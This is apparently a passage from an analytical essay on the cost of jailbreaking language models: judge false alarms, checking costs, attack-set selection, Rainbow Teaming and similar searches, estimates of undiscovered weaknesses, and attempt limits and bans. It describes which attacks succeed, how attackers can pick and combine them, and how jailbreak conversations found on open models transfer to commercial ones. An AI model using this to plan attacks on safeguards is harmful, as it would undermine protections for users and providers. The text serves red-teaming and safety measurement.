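share of flagged responses that are real = (TPR × p) ÷ [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, and a judge flags 90% of successes and 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts there are about 10 successes, of which the judge flags 9. It also flags about 50 of the 990 failures, so only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged responses, or 15%, are real successes. With the same judge and an attack that succeeds on 30% of attempts, 89% of flagged responses are real successes.

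If the judge caught every successful attack, the share of flagged responses that are real successes would rise only from 15% to 17%, because nearly all the error comes from failed attempts that the judge flags as successes. For half of the flagged responses to be real successes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A researcher who trusted this judge would report an ASR@100 of 99% for that attack.

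Something close to this happened when Zhang and colleagues scored the same stored responses with two judges. For Best-of-N on Gemma, behind a defence that paraphrases requests, a judge that checks whether the response carries out the task counted 1.9% of attempts as successes. WildGuard, a classifier designed to detect harmful content, counted 18.2%. Over 100 attempts per request, the success rates were 41% with the first judge and 99% with WildGuard. The researchers found that the classifier reacted to harmful wording that the responses repeated from the request. This was the largest gap among their 31 comparisons. In most of the others, the two judges' success rates after 100 attempts were within ten percentage points of each other.

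*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses that are hard to classify. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept the responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. On a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did on average only slightly better than chance. The test was harsh because the selection had already removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. An attacker who uses a second judge to sort flagged responses faces the same difficulty.

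The study recommends multiplying a measured attack success rate (ASR) by the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This correction is too severe when a request has several flagged responses. If each of six flagged responses independently has a 15% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 62%. The chance is lower if the judge keeps repeating the same mistake. The study therefore also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

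### What checking adds to the price

An attacker can check flagged responses more carefully, by reading them, asking an expert or trying out what they describe. Suppose a check never errs and costs as much as c attempts, and let f be the share of all responses that the judge flags. Each attempt then costs 1 + c × f on average and yields a confirmed success with probability TPR × p, so

cost of a confirmed success = (1 + c × f) ÷ (TPR × p)

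In the example, TPR × p is 0.9% and f is 5.85%. If checks use none of the budget, a confirmed success takes 1 ÷ 0.009, or about 111 attempts on average. The judge flags an average of 6.5 responses over those attempts. If each check uses as much budget as 20 attempts, the checks add the equivalent of 130 attempts, and the total is about 241.

Checking every response without a judge would cost 2,100, so even a judge that is wrong about most of what it flags saves a great deal. The judge stops being useful only when a check costs less than about an eighth of an attempt, because it is then better to check everything and catch the 10% of successes that the judge misses.

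How strict the judge should be also depends on how much of the budget each check uses. A stricter judge than the 90% one might catch only half of the successes but raise false alarms on just 0.5% of failures. If a check uses as much budget as 20 attempts, the two judges need almost the same total budget, equivalent to 241 attempts for the 90% judge and 240 for the stricter one. The 90% judge needs less if a check is equivalent to five attempts (144 against 210), and the stricter judge needs much less if it is equivalent to 100 (399 against 761).

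### An audit of two judges

This calculation can use measured values from Biroli's human audit in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli ran 10,000 variants of each request on the smaller Qwen2.5 model and scored the four million responses with two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier. He then labelled 500 of these responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, set aside 37 as unclear, and weighted the rest by how common each combination of verdicts was. He counted a response as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form.

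| | Granite Guardian | HarmBench classifier | Both judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | about 174,000 | about 11,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flagged responses that were harmful | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Share caught of the harmful responses that either judge flagged | 85% | 30% | 15% |

The 95% intervals for the first two judges' shares, 9 to 23% and 70 to 86%, do not overlap, so the difference between them is clear. Granite wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless responses, close to the 5% in the worked example, and the result was also close to the example's 15%.

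The less accurate judge can still serve an attacker better. By the audit's figures, an attacker using Granite gets a real success roughly every 161 attempts and has to check seven flagged responses to identify it. With HarmBench, a real success takes about 450 attempts but only 1.3 checks. Granite therefore takes less total effort when a check takes less effort than about 50 attempts, and HarmBench does when a check takes more. Requiring both judges to agree takes about 900 attempts per success and saves hardly any checks compared with HarmBench alone.

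The judges may also have missed most of the successes. Of 96 clearly labelled responses that neither judge had flagged, three (3%) were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged responses would include about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 among the flagged ones. Even the low end of the 95% interval, about 1%, would give around 40,000. An attacker who relied on these judges would have discarded more successes than they found. Most of the missed answers may have been weak, though, because the definition of harm was broad and each response was capped at 96 tokens.

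A judge's accuracy in one test doesn't carry over to another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successes, and 84% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models used as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the successes, though 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were real successes.

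The 84% would be much lower if successes were rare. If half of Gao's responses were real successes, the classifier must have flagged about 19% of the failures. At that rate, with p = 1%, only 5% of the responses it flagged would be real successes. In Biroli's audit, however, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless responses. The rates probably differ because the failures differ. A long run of attempts produces mostly refusals and nonsense, which are easy to reject, whereas a set of responses chosen to test judges contains more borderline cases. An attacker therefore needs to know the classifier's false-alarm rate on their own failures.

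### Correct answers and convincing ones

These audits measure whether the target complied. Someone who wants to use the answer also needs it to be correct, and a person without expertise may not be able to tell whether it is.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was an early report that automated judges can overrate responses to jailbreaks. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses from four models to 60 harmful requests under 17 attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 higher on average than the labellers did, and four other judges in use at the time scored them 0.15 to 0.35 higher. The HarmBench classifier and the paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, were within 0.03 of the labellers on average.

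StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and any other response as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A wrong answer can therefore get full marks if it is detailed and confident. The benchmark limits this problem by including only questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This makes responses easy to check but excludes the requests a non-expert would struggle with most.

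*A Coin Flip for Safety* separates compliance from correctness in its labelling. Its labellers were told to count a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the code it wrote wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. People without special training can evidently recognise compliance, but their labels don't show whether they could recognise a correct answer.

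None of these studies gave the same harmful answers to experts and non-experts to see who could pick out the correct ones. The indirect evidence is about how often attacks make answers worse. If they seldom do, an attacker who can't check the answers loses less.

Souly and colleagues found that attacks could considerably reduce the quality of a model's answers. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without any attack, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured the loss on questions with known answers. In the worst case, the rewriting attack PAIR reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 91%. Some attacks caused almost no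 loss, and an attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how much it would reduce quality.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. *The Jailbreak Tax* had found no such improvement between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, so size alone may not explain the difference.

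Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, and an attacker can't check its answers. A loss of 33.1% leaves 54% correct, and a loss of 7.7% leaves 74%. In the second case the attacker is nearly as well off as an ordinary user, who also can't tell which answers are wrong.

A non-expert would probably do somewhat worse than these figures, for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each attack and set of questions and reported the most accurate, which a non-expert couldn't pick out without knowing the right answers. Second, the loss was larger on questions that need a lot of reasoning (21.8% averaged over the models) than on questions that mainly need recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

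How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on the attacker and the request. An expert may need only a minute to reject a bad answer that a novice could test only by acting on it. If the request is for a program, running the program may be enough to check it.

### Decoys that look like successes

Defenders sometimes make a successful break-in harder to recognise by setting up honeypots, decoy machines that imitate vulnerable ones so that intruders waste time on them. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied how much of an automated attacker's budget these decoys use up. In an isolated laboratory network, they put 8 decoys among 12 genuinely vulnerable machines. An agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini had a budget of between $1 and $5 for model calls to break into as many genuine machines as possible. It was capable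 of breaking into at most four of them.

The full strategy screened machines for signs of a decoy before attacking them, checked again after getting in, and lowered a machine's priority as more money was spent on it. Xie and colleagues compared it with choosing machines at random and with dividing the budget equally. They also removed the checks one at a time. They ran every condition three times, and the table gives the total number of genuine machines across the three runs with a $5 budget, out of a possible 12.

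| Strategy | Genuine machines confirmed in three runs | Average spent on decoys per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full strategy | 11 | $0.18 |
| No check before attacking | 10 | $0.61 |
| No check after getting in | 8 | $0.31 |
| Equal division of the budget | 9 | $0.23 |
| Random choice | 7 | $0.20 |

These differences are small, and each strategy had only three runs. The full strategy beat the version without a first check by one machine. With a budget of $1, all three main strategies confirmed one machine in three runs, because getting into any machine used up most of the money.

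Without any rule for stopping, the agent spent 50 cents on each decoy it entered, a tenth of the largest budget. The check after entry cut this to about 4 cents. It cost little compared with the spending it prevented, as in the calculation with a cheap check and an expensive false success. But the money spent on decoys is only part of the loss. Removing the check after entry raised that spending by just 13 cents per run, yet the agent confirmed one fewer machine per run. Xie and colleagues attribute this to less efficient use of the rest of the budget, though chance could also explain part of it.

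That check worked on all 16 machines the researchers tried it on, partly because of how they had set up the network. The check relied on a type of outgoing connection that they allowed from every genuine machine and blocked from every decoy. A real network would rarely separate the two so neatly, so the check would make some mistakes there.

### A reliable attack or a severe one

Suppose a red teamer has one attack that exposes a mild failure 30% of the time and another that exposes a severe failure 1% of the time. With the 90% judge, and checks that each use as much budget as 20 attempts, a confirmed success uses the budget of about 26 attempts for the mild failure and 241 for the severe one. If every success counts, the rare attack is worth using only when a severe success is worth more than about nine mild ones. If checks used no budget, that threshold would be 30. Checking lowers it because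 even the reliable attack needs at least one check per confirmed success.

Someone who will use only the best success has to consider the size of the budget. If recognition is perfect, the comparison looks like this:

| Attempts available | Chance that the rare attack succeeds | How many times as valuable its success must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95% | 1.05 |

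With a small budget, the rare attack is the better choice only if the failure it finds is far more serious, but with a large budget a slightly more serious failure is enough. The red teamer can also use the reliable attack until it succeeds and then spend the remaining attempts on the rare one. With 20 attempts, the reliable attack takes about three on average to succeed, and using it first lowers the chance of also finding the severe failure only from 18% to 15%.

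An attack can have a high success rate even if few of its successes contain usable detail. Zhang and colleagues had a model grade the re-encoding attack's successes by severity. On Llama 3.1 8B with one defence in place, 53% were empty structure or a restatement of the task, 35% described the harmful task in general terms, and 12% gave usable detail. Without the defence, the share with usable detail was within four percentage points of this. If about one success in eight is usable, the attack, which succeeds on 50% of attempts, gives usable detail on about 6%. The researchers had too few comparable successes from Best-of-N to show whether its answers were better.

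Severity is a poor guide if the attacker ignores the chance that a success is false. Xie and colleagues ranked the machines that had passed the first screening by the official severity scores of their vulnerabilities. On average, 1.9 of the top three were genuine, compared with 2.25 in a random order, presumably because people design decoys to look attractive. When the ranking also accounted for how likely each machine was to be genuine, all of the top three were genuine.

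A developer can't dismiss a severe failure just because it is hard to find, since one person can find it and share it with others. Hughes and colleagues found that successful Best-of-N text inputs worked again 15 to 46% of the time when repeated. At those rates, someone who is given such an input would need between two and seven attempts on average. The finder can also tell them what a real success looks like.

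## What makes one attack different from another

A fresh attack is worth more than a retry only if it can succeed where the old attack fails. The argument for breadth assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, but real attacks overlap. Suppose an attacker has tested three attacks on the same 100 requests:

| Attack | Requests it breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 60 | 60% |
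| B | 1 to 58 | 58% |
| C | 81 to 100 | 20% |

If the attacker can use only two of them, A and C are a better choice than A and B, even though B alone breaks nearly three times as many requests as C. A and C together break 80 requests, while A and B break 60, the same as A alone. If A and B had failed independently, the pair would have broken about 83 requests (1 − 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.83).

To an attacker who already has other attacks, the value of a new one is the number of requests on which it succeeds and the others fail. The gain that Shukla and colleagues found from trying five distinct attacks per request therefore depended on the attacks failing on different requests.

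### Choosing a set of attacks

Picking the k attacks that together break the most requests is a maximum coverage problem. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as k grows, because there are about 12 million ways to choose five attacks from 70 and about 10^17 ways to choose 20.

A greedy algorithm is much faster. It starts with the attack that breaks the most requests, then repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most requests not yet broken. In the example, it picks A, then C, because C adds 20 requests and B adds none.

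The greedy choice isn't always the best, but it can't be very bad. Suppose the best k attacks break M requests, and the greedy list has broken g so far. The best k attacks would together add at least M − g requests, so at least one of them adds (M − g)/k or more, and the greedy choice adds no fewer. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps

requests broken by the greedy list ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × M > (1 − 1/e) × M

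where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. For two attacks the guarantee is 75%, and a bad case can come close to it. Suppose D breaks requests 1 to 50, E breaks 51 to 100, and F breaks 25 to 76. The greedy algorithm starts with F, which breaks 52, and whichever attack it adds next brings the total to only 76. D and E would have broken all 100.

The guarantee holds when every attack costs the same. When costs differ, ranking attacks by requests added per unit of cost can do much worse, because a cheap early purchase may leave too little of the budget for a better attack, as in Kadane's knapsack problem.

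Any such choice of attacks also depends on the requests used to test them. An attack that works on test requests where the others fail may add nothing on new requests, so the attacker should check the chosen attacks on requests not used to choose them.

### Dividing queries among attacks on image classifiers

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used a greedy rule to decide how many queries each attack in a set should get. The tests were on image classifiers, not language models. The attacks make small changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it, and a stronger attack needs a smaller change. A query was one forward or backward pass through the model, which requires white-box access.

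The total budget was 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, with at most 1,000 for any single run of an attack. At each step, the rule gave more queries to the attack that would most reduce the gap between the set's results and the best results of the whole pool, per added query. Scionis and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and don't claim the 1 − 1/e guarantee for it.

For attacks that change as few pixels as possible, the rule gave 8,500 of the 12,000 queries to one method: 900 for its basic run, 4,400 for restarts from other random starting points, and 3,200 for runs aimed at particular wrong labels. A second method got 3,200 queries and a third got 300. Evidently, a strong attack can justify many retries, and a weak one can justify a brief trial if it finds something the strong one misses.

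The researchers chose the allocations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, where the allocations worked almost as well. Extra queries helped little. For three of the four measures of a change's size, the sets reached 97.8% to 99.3% of the full pool's performance with 4,000 queries, and tripling the budget added 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

For those three measures, the largest sets matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, in 35 of 39 comparisons over the whole range of change sizes. At the single size testers normally use for AutoAttack, they did so in 28 of 39, and AutoAttack used fewer queries, at most about 7,000 per image.

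These numbers don't apply to language models, whose attacks may overlap by a different amount. Researchers could use the same procedure on language models if they recorded which requests each attack breaks at each budget.

### Five measures of difference

Without such a record, testers often use other measures of how different two attacks are. Each can mislead.

| Measure | Two attacks count as different if | How it can mislead |
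|---|---|---|
| Wording | They share few sequences of words | A paraphrase or a random misspelling looks new |
| Embedding distance | A model represents their texts by lists of numbers that point in different directions | One trick applied to two topics looks like two tricks |
| Attack strategy | A judge gives them different labels, such as role play or slang | One text can fit several labels, and the judge can be wrong |
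| Requests broken | They succeed on different requests | Luck can make one attack look like two |
| Underlying weakness | Repairing the flaw behind one leaves the other working | The answer depends on how broad the repair is |

Wording and embedding distance take little compute to measure, but they describe the text, not its effect. Best-of-N scores well on wording because every altered version is different, even though all of them use the same trick. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, point out that prompts far apart by either measure may still be the same kind of attack. A tester who discards prompts below a minimum distance also loses good attacks if the minimum is too high and keeps near-copies if it's too low.

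The set of requests broken is the right measure of how attacks differ for an attacker who wants successes on many requests, but it is noisy when each request is tried only once. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on every request. Two runs over 100 requests would each break about 50, with only about 25 in common, so the two runs would look like different attacks. When comparing attacks A and B, a second run of A is a useful control. If A and B together break no more requests than two runs of A, then B adds no more than a retry of A would. This control fails if the second run duplicates the first, as can happen at temperature 0. The measure also fails when two attacks both break every request, because they look identical however differently they work.

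Developers care most about the weakness behind an attack, which they can only infer. One test is to repair the model against some attacks and see which others stop working. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from an automated search. The success rate of 300 other prompts from the same kind of search fell from 92% to 0.3%. The 300 prompts evidently did not represent 300 separate weaknesses, although a model that had become more cautious about everything would give a similar result. A new search against the repaired model reached a 39% success rate, so the repair had not removed every weakness that the search could find.

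### Why training for success leads to repetition

A tester who wants to find many distinct weaknesses can't just train an attacker model to succeed as often as possible. Suppose prompt X succeeds 90% of the time and a very different prompt, Y, succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker that always sends X gets an average reward of 0.90, while one that alternates between them gets 0.85. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards X, and the results omit the weakness that Y exploits.

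Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If r(x) is the reward for prompt x and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal attacker sends x with probability proportional to

(probability of x before training) × e^(r(x)/λ)

If X and Y were equally likely before training, a weak penalty of λ = 0.02 makes X about 150 times as likely as Y, while λ = 0.1 makes it only 2.7 times as likely. The stronger penalty therefore gives more variety, but it lowers the success rate because it also keeps more of the useless prompts, which vastly outnumber the good ones.

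Another training method, GFlowNets, is designed to make the attacker send each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which would give X 53% and Y 47%. This helps, but it spreads the attempts over prompts, not strategies. If one strategy has 1,000 effective wordings and another has ten, the first still gets about 99% of the attempts.

### One winner per cell

Rainbow Teaming avoids the problem by comparing each attack only with others of the same kind. It uses a grid with ten categories of harm on one side and ten styles of attack on the other, and keeps one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, usually one whose current prompt is weak. The method discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's. Otherwise it sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge compares the response with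 the response to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful response.

A mediocre prompt in an unusual style can therefore stay in the grid, and may later lead to a better prompt in another cell. Versions of the search that did not use earlier prompts, or that improved each cell separately, did worse. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

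The grid alone did not ensure variety, because one effective prompt can suit many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had copied its best prompts across the grid, which made the collection worse even though its success rate was higher.

The labels can also be misleading, because Rainbow Teaming files each new prompt under the cell it asked the rewriting model to target, without checking where the prompt belongs. When Wang and colleagues ran the method on three targets and had judges assign the labels, its prompts covered only 40% to 66% of a similar grid with 154 cells. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

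Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming keeps the grid but trains attacker models to fill it. In each training step, an attacker gets a category of harm and a style to aim for, and its reward is

(probability of the right category) × (probability of the right style) × (harm score)

Suppose the assigned style is slang. A role-play prompt with a harm score of 0.9 receives almost no reward if the judge assigns only a 5% probability that it is slang, whereas a clear slang prompt with a harm score of 0.4 receives much more. The method also divides the styles among four attackers and regularly reassigns them according to which styles each attacker produces most. It stores earlier prompts separately for each cell so that common types don't displace rare ones.

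With the same number of training steps and evaluations, the four attackers covered 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 74% to 80% for GFlowNets and 58% to 68% for ordinary training on success. A cell counts as covered if it contains any prompt, however weak, so these are not success rates. Wang and colleagues' method also has the highest total harm score over all cells, mainly because it found more kinds of attacks rather than more harmful ones. Dividing each total by the number of filled cells gives an average score of about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma 2 9B, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen2.5 7B.

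The comparison favours the new method because its training rewarded the same labels that the test counted. To check this, the researchers had a different model relabel the styles. Total scores fell slightly on all three targets, but the new method still led by 25% to 34%. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on the original labelling model, though it may depend on the list of styles, which stayed the same.

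### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

A fixed list of requests also limits what a search can find. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with 14 policies, each a description of prohibited content, and counts any violation as a success. An attacker model writes prompts from the policy alone, without human-written strategies or repeated refinement, and in the main experiment it wrote 20,000 per policy. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success only if all five answers were harmful. This rule selects reliable attacks, since a prompt that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing.

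The researchers measure three goals besides the success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of the prompts succeed.
- Diversity is the average number of topic clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.
- Fidelity shows how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It divides the perplexity of real prompts (how unpredictable a language model finds them) by that of the generated ones, so a value of 0.5 means that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity.

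They then trained the attacker on pairs of better and worse prompts, choosing the pairs to favour different goals.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, asked for new topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards real users' language | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
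| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and realistic prompts | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained on varied successes and realistic prompts | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate but lowered diversity and fidelity, which is consistent with the argument about X and Y. Removing near-duplicates from the training data then almost doubled diversity, but reduced the success rate by 3.7 points and the number of policies by one. Adding realistic prompts raised fidelity but reduced the success rate by 5.3 points. Combining both changes gave better results than the untrained attacker on every measure. Asking the untrained attacker for new topics or steering it towards real users' language also reduced its success rate, by between 4.8 and 8.5 points,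 and its number of policies by one.

A developer looking for flaws to repair would probably accept the 3.7-point loss. Fidelity matters more to someone estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, because an attack in language that no user would write is weak evidence about normal use.

The diversity score counts clusters of text embeddings, so, like embedding distance, it may count one trick used on many topics as many findings. Hu and colleagues chose several of the thresholds by hand and regard the study as a proof of concept. They left out commercial reasoning models such as GPT-5, partly because of the cost.

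### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Testers should continue while they keep finding new weaknesses, and consider stopping or changing method once they find only old ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this directly as the number of unique, confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time. The pattern of repeats gives more information, because findings that have turned up only once suggest that there are more to find.

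The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a tester has n observations, and f₁ kinds of finding have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

This is because, for an observation picked at random from the record, its kind is absent from the other n − 1 observations exactly when that kind appears only once, which has probability f₁/n.

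Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts, gets 50 confirmed successes, and traces them to 12 weaknesses. Five of the weaknesses account for 41 successes, two account for two each, and five account for one each. The chance that the next success reveals a new weakness is about 5/50, or 10%. A success takes 40 attempts on average, so the team should expect to need about 400 attempts to find the next new weakness. If another type of attack would probably find one in fewer attempts, the team should switch.

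A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the total number of weaknesses. With S kinds found so far and f₂ kinds seen exactly twice,

estimated total = S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here that is 12 + 0.98 × 25/4, or about 18, so about six weaknesses remain undiscovered. When counts are small, one more success can change this estimate a lot. If the next success repeated one of the five singletons, f₁ would fall to 4 and f₂ would rise to 3, and the estimate of undiscovered weaknesses would drop from about six to fewer than three.

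Ecologists use these formulas to estimate undiscovered species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, which means testing software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The "species" are the different paths that inputs take through a program. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 447 paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs. The estimate was therefore seven new paths per million inputs, or one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared just once, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, which might have persuaded a tester to continue.

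The estimate of the total number of paths was less accurate. At 12 hours, the Chao1 formula implied about 6,400. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the formula put the total at 5,408.

The week of fuzzing produced no crashes, but the method is still useful. An undiscovered crash would also be an undiscovered path, so the chance of a new crash is at most the chance of a new path. A red team with no successes can't get such a limit from its list of weaknesses, because f₁ is zero and the estimate would be zero too. It would have to sort all responses into kinds, including the harmless ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a related estimator to language models, but to measure knowledge that a model has not yet expressed.

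### When the estimate goes wrong

The Good-Turing estimate describes the next observation from the same source, but an attacker who learns from earlier results changes the source. As a fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular fault rises, so an early estimate can understate the remaining risk. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this error adaptive bias. The estimate is too high, however, if one input can reveal several connected parts of a program at once, a problem that *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) aims to correct.

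What the ratio measures also depends on who does the sampling. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same ratio to decide when software is ready for release. The ratio estimates the chance that the next user meets an unknown fault if the observations come from ordinary users. Observations from a fuzzer or a red team show only what that fuzzer or team would find next, so a red team's 10% can't be applied to an attacker who uses other methods.

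On average, the ratio overstates the chance of a new finding, but in a single test it can be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of runs. A developer who needs a safe upper limit should add a margin for random variation.

The red team also has to log every success before it removes duplicates. A list with one entry per fault makes every fault a singleton, so the estimate is always 100%. A Rainbow Teaming grid has the same problem because it keeps only the best prompt in each cell.

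The estimate also depends on what counts as a different finding. If all 50 successes in the example have different wording, sorting them by wording gives 50 singletons and an estimated 100% chance that the next success is new. Sorting them into four broad categories of harm, each with several successes, gives no singletons and an estimated chance of zero. Only the 10% from sorting by weakness estimates how likely the next success is to reveal something new for the developer to repair.

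## How defences change the price of retrying and switching

Repairing a weakness stops an attack from working for everyone who uses it. Many other defences leave the attack working but raise the target's work factor, the effort needed to attack it successfully, so fewer people find the attack worthwhile. They also change how retrying the same attack compares with switching to another.

### Limits on attempts

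The simplest such defence is to allow fewer attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* shows how much this would have helped against one attack, which made up to 100 attempts on each of 50 requests. An attacker model wrote a new conversation for each attempt, guided by how harmful the earlier responses were. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack got at least a nearly complete harmful answer (a score of 4 or 5 out of 5) and the percentage on which it got a fully detailed one (a score of 5).

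| Target | Score 4+, 10 attempts | Score 4+, 50 attempts | Score 4+, 100 attempts | Score 5, 10 attempts | Score 5, 50 attempts | Score 5, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40 | 74 | 90 | 28 | 46 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 96 | 100 | 48 | 78 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 88 | 94 |

The researchers conclude that limits protect stronger models much more than weaker ones, which is right for nearly complete answers. A limit of ten attempts would have cut the success rate on gpt-oss-120B from 90% to 40% and made no difference on Qwen3-8B. But a limit can also protect a weak model if the attacker needs a fully detailed answer. For those answers, the same limit would have cut the rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 90% to 36%, a larger fall than on gpt-oss-120B.

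The researchers also write that attempts beyond the 50th bring limited benefit. That isn't true for fully detailed answers from gpt-oss-120B: the last 50 attempts added 26 percentage points, and the 40 before them added 18.

A limit on attempts doesn't restrict preparation, so it favours attacks that do most of their computation away from the target. In the earlier example, a template uses 1 unit of the budget and succeeds 8% of the time, while a long search uses 10 units and succeeds 30% of the time. If the search runs on the attacker's own computer and sends the target only its final result, it counts as one attempt. With a budget of 30 units and independent attempts, 30 templates have a 92% chance of at least one success, and three searches have a 66% chance. If the provider allows only three attempts, three templates have a 22% chance, so the searches are the better choice.

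An attacker can also do the whole search on a downloaded model. *ContextualJailbreak* took the 40 most harmful conversations it had found against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to commercial models. They drew complete or nearly complete answers in 70% of cases from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but in only 17.5% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attempt limit on GPT-5 would have done little to stop these attacks.

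The experiment counted attempts per request. A provider can't easily do this because it doesn't know which messages are attempts at the same request. A limit of ten messages a day would stop ordinary users long before it stopped a patient attacker. Providers therefore have reason to count only suspicious messages and act against the accounts that send them.

### Bans

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p per attempt, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. An attempt then ends in success with probability p, in a ban with probability (1 − p)b, and otherwise leaves the attacker where they started. Only the first two outcomes end the run, so

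P(success before a ban) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b]

An attacker who can open new accounts will lose b(1 − p)/p of them per success on average. If replacing an account costs as much as A attempts,

cost of a success = [1 + A × b × (1 − p)] ÷ p

The table uses b = 5% and A = 100, both invented.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success before a ban | Cost of a success without bans | Cost of a success with bans |
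|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 100 | 595 |
| 10% | 69% | 10 | 55 |
| 50% | 95% | 2 | 7 |

Bans hurt unreliable attacks more than reliable ones, and the difference is largest when the attacker can't get another account. If the attacker can get one, bans raise the cost about sixfold for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time and 5.5-fold for one that succeeds 10% of the time, so they barely change how the two attacks compare.

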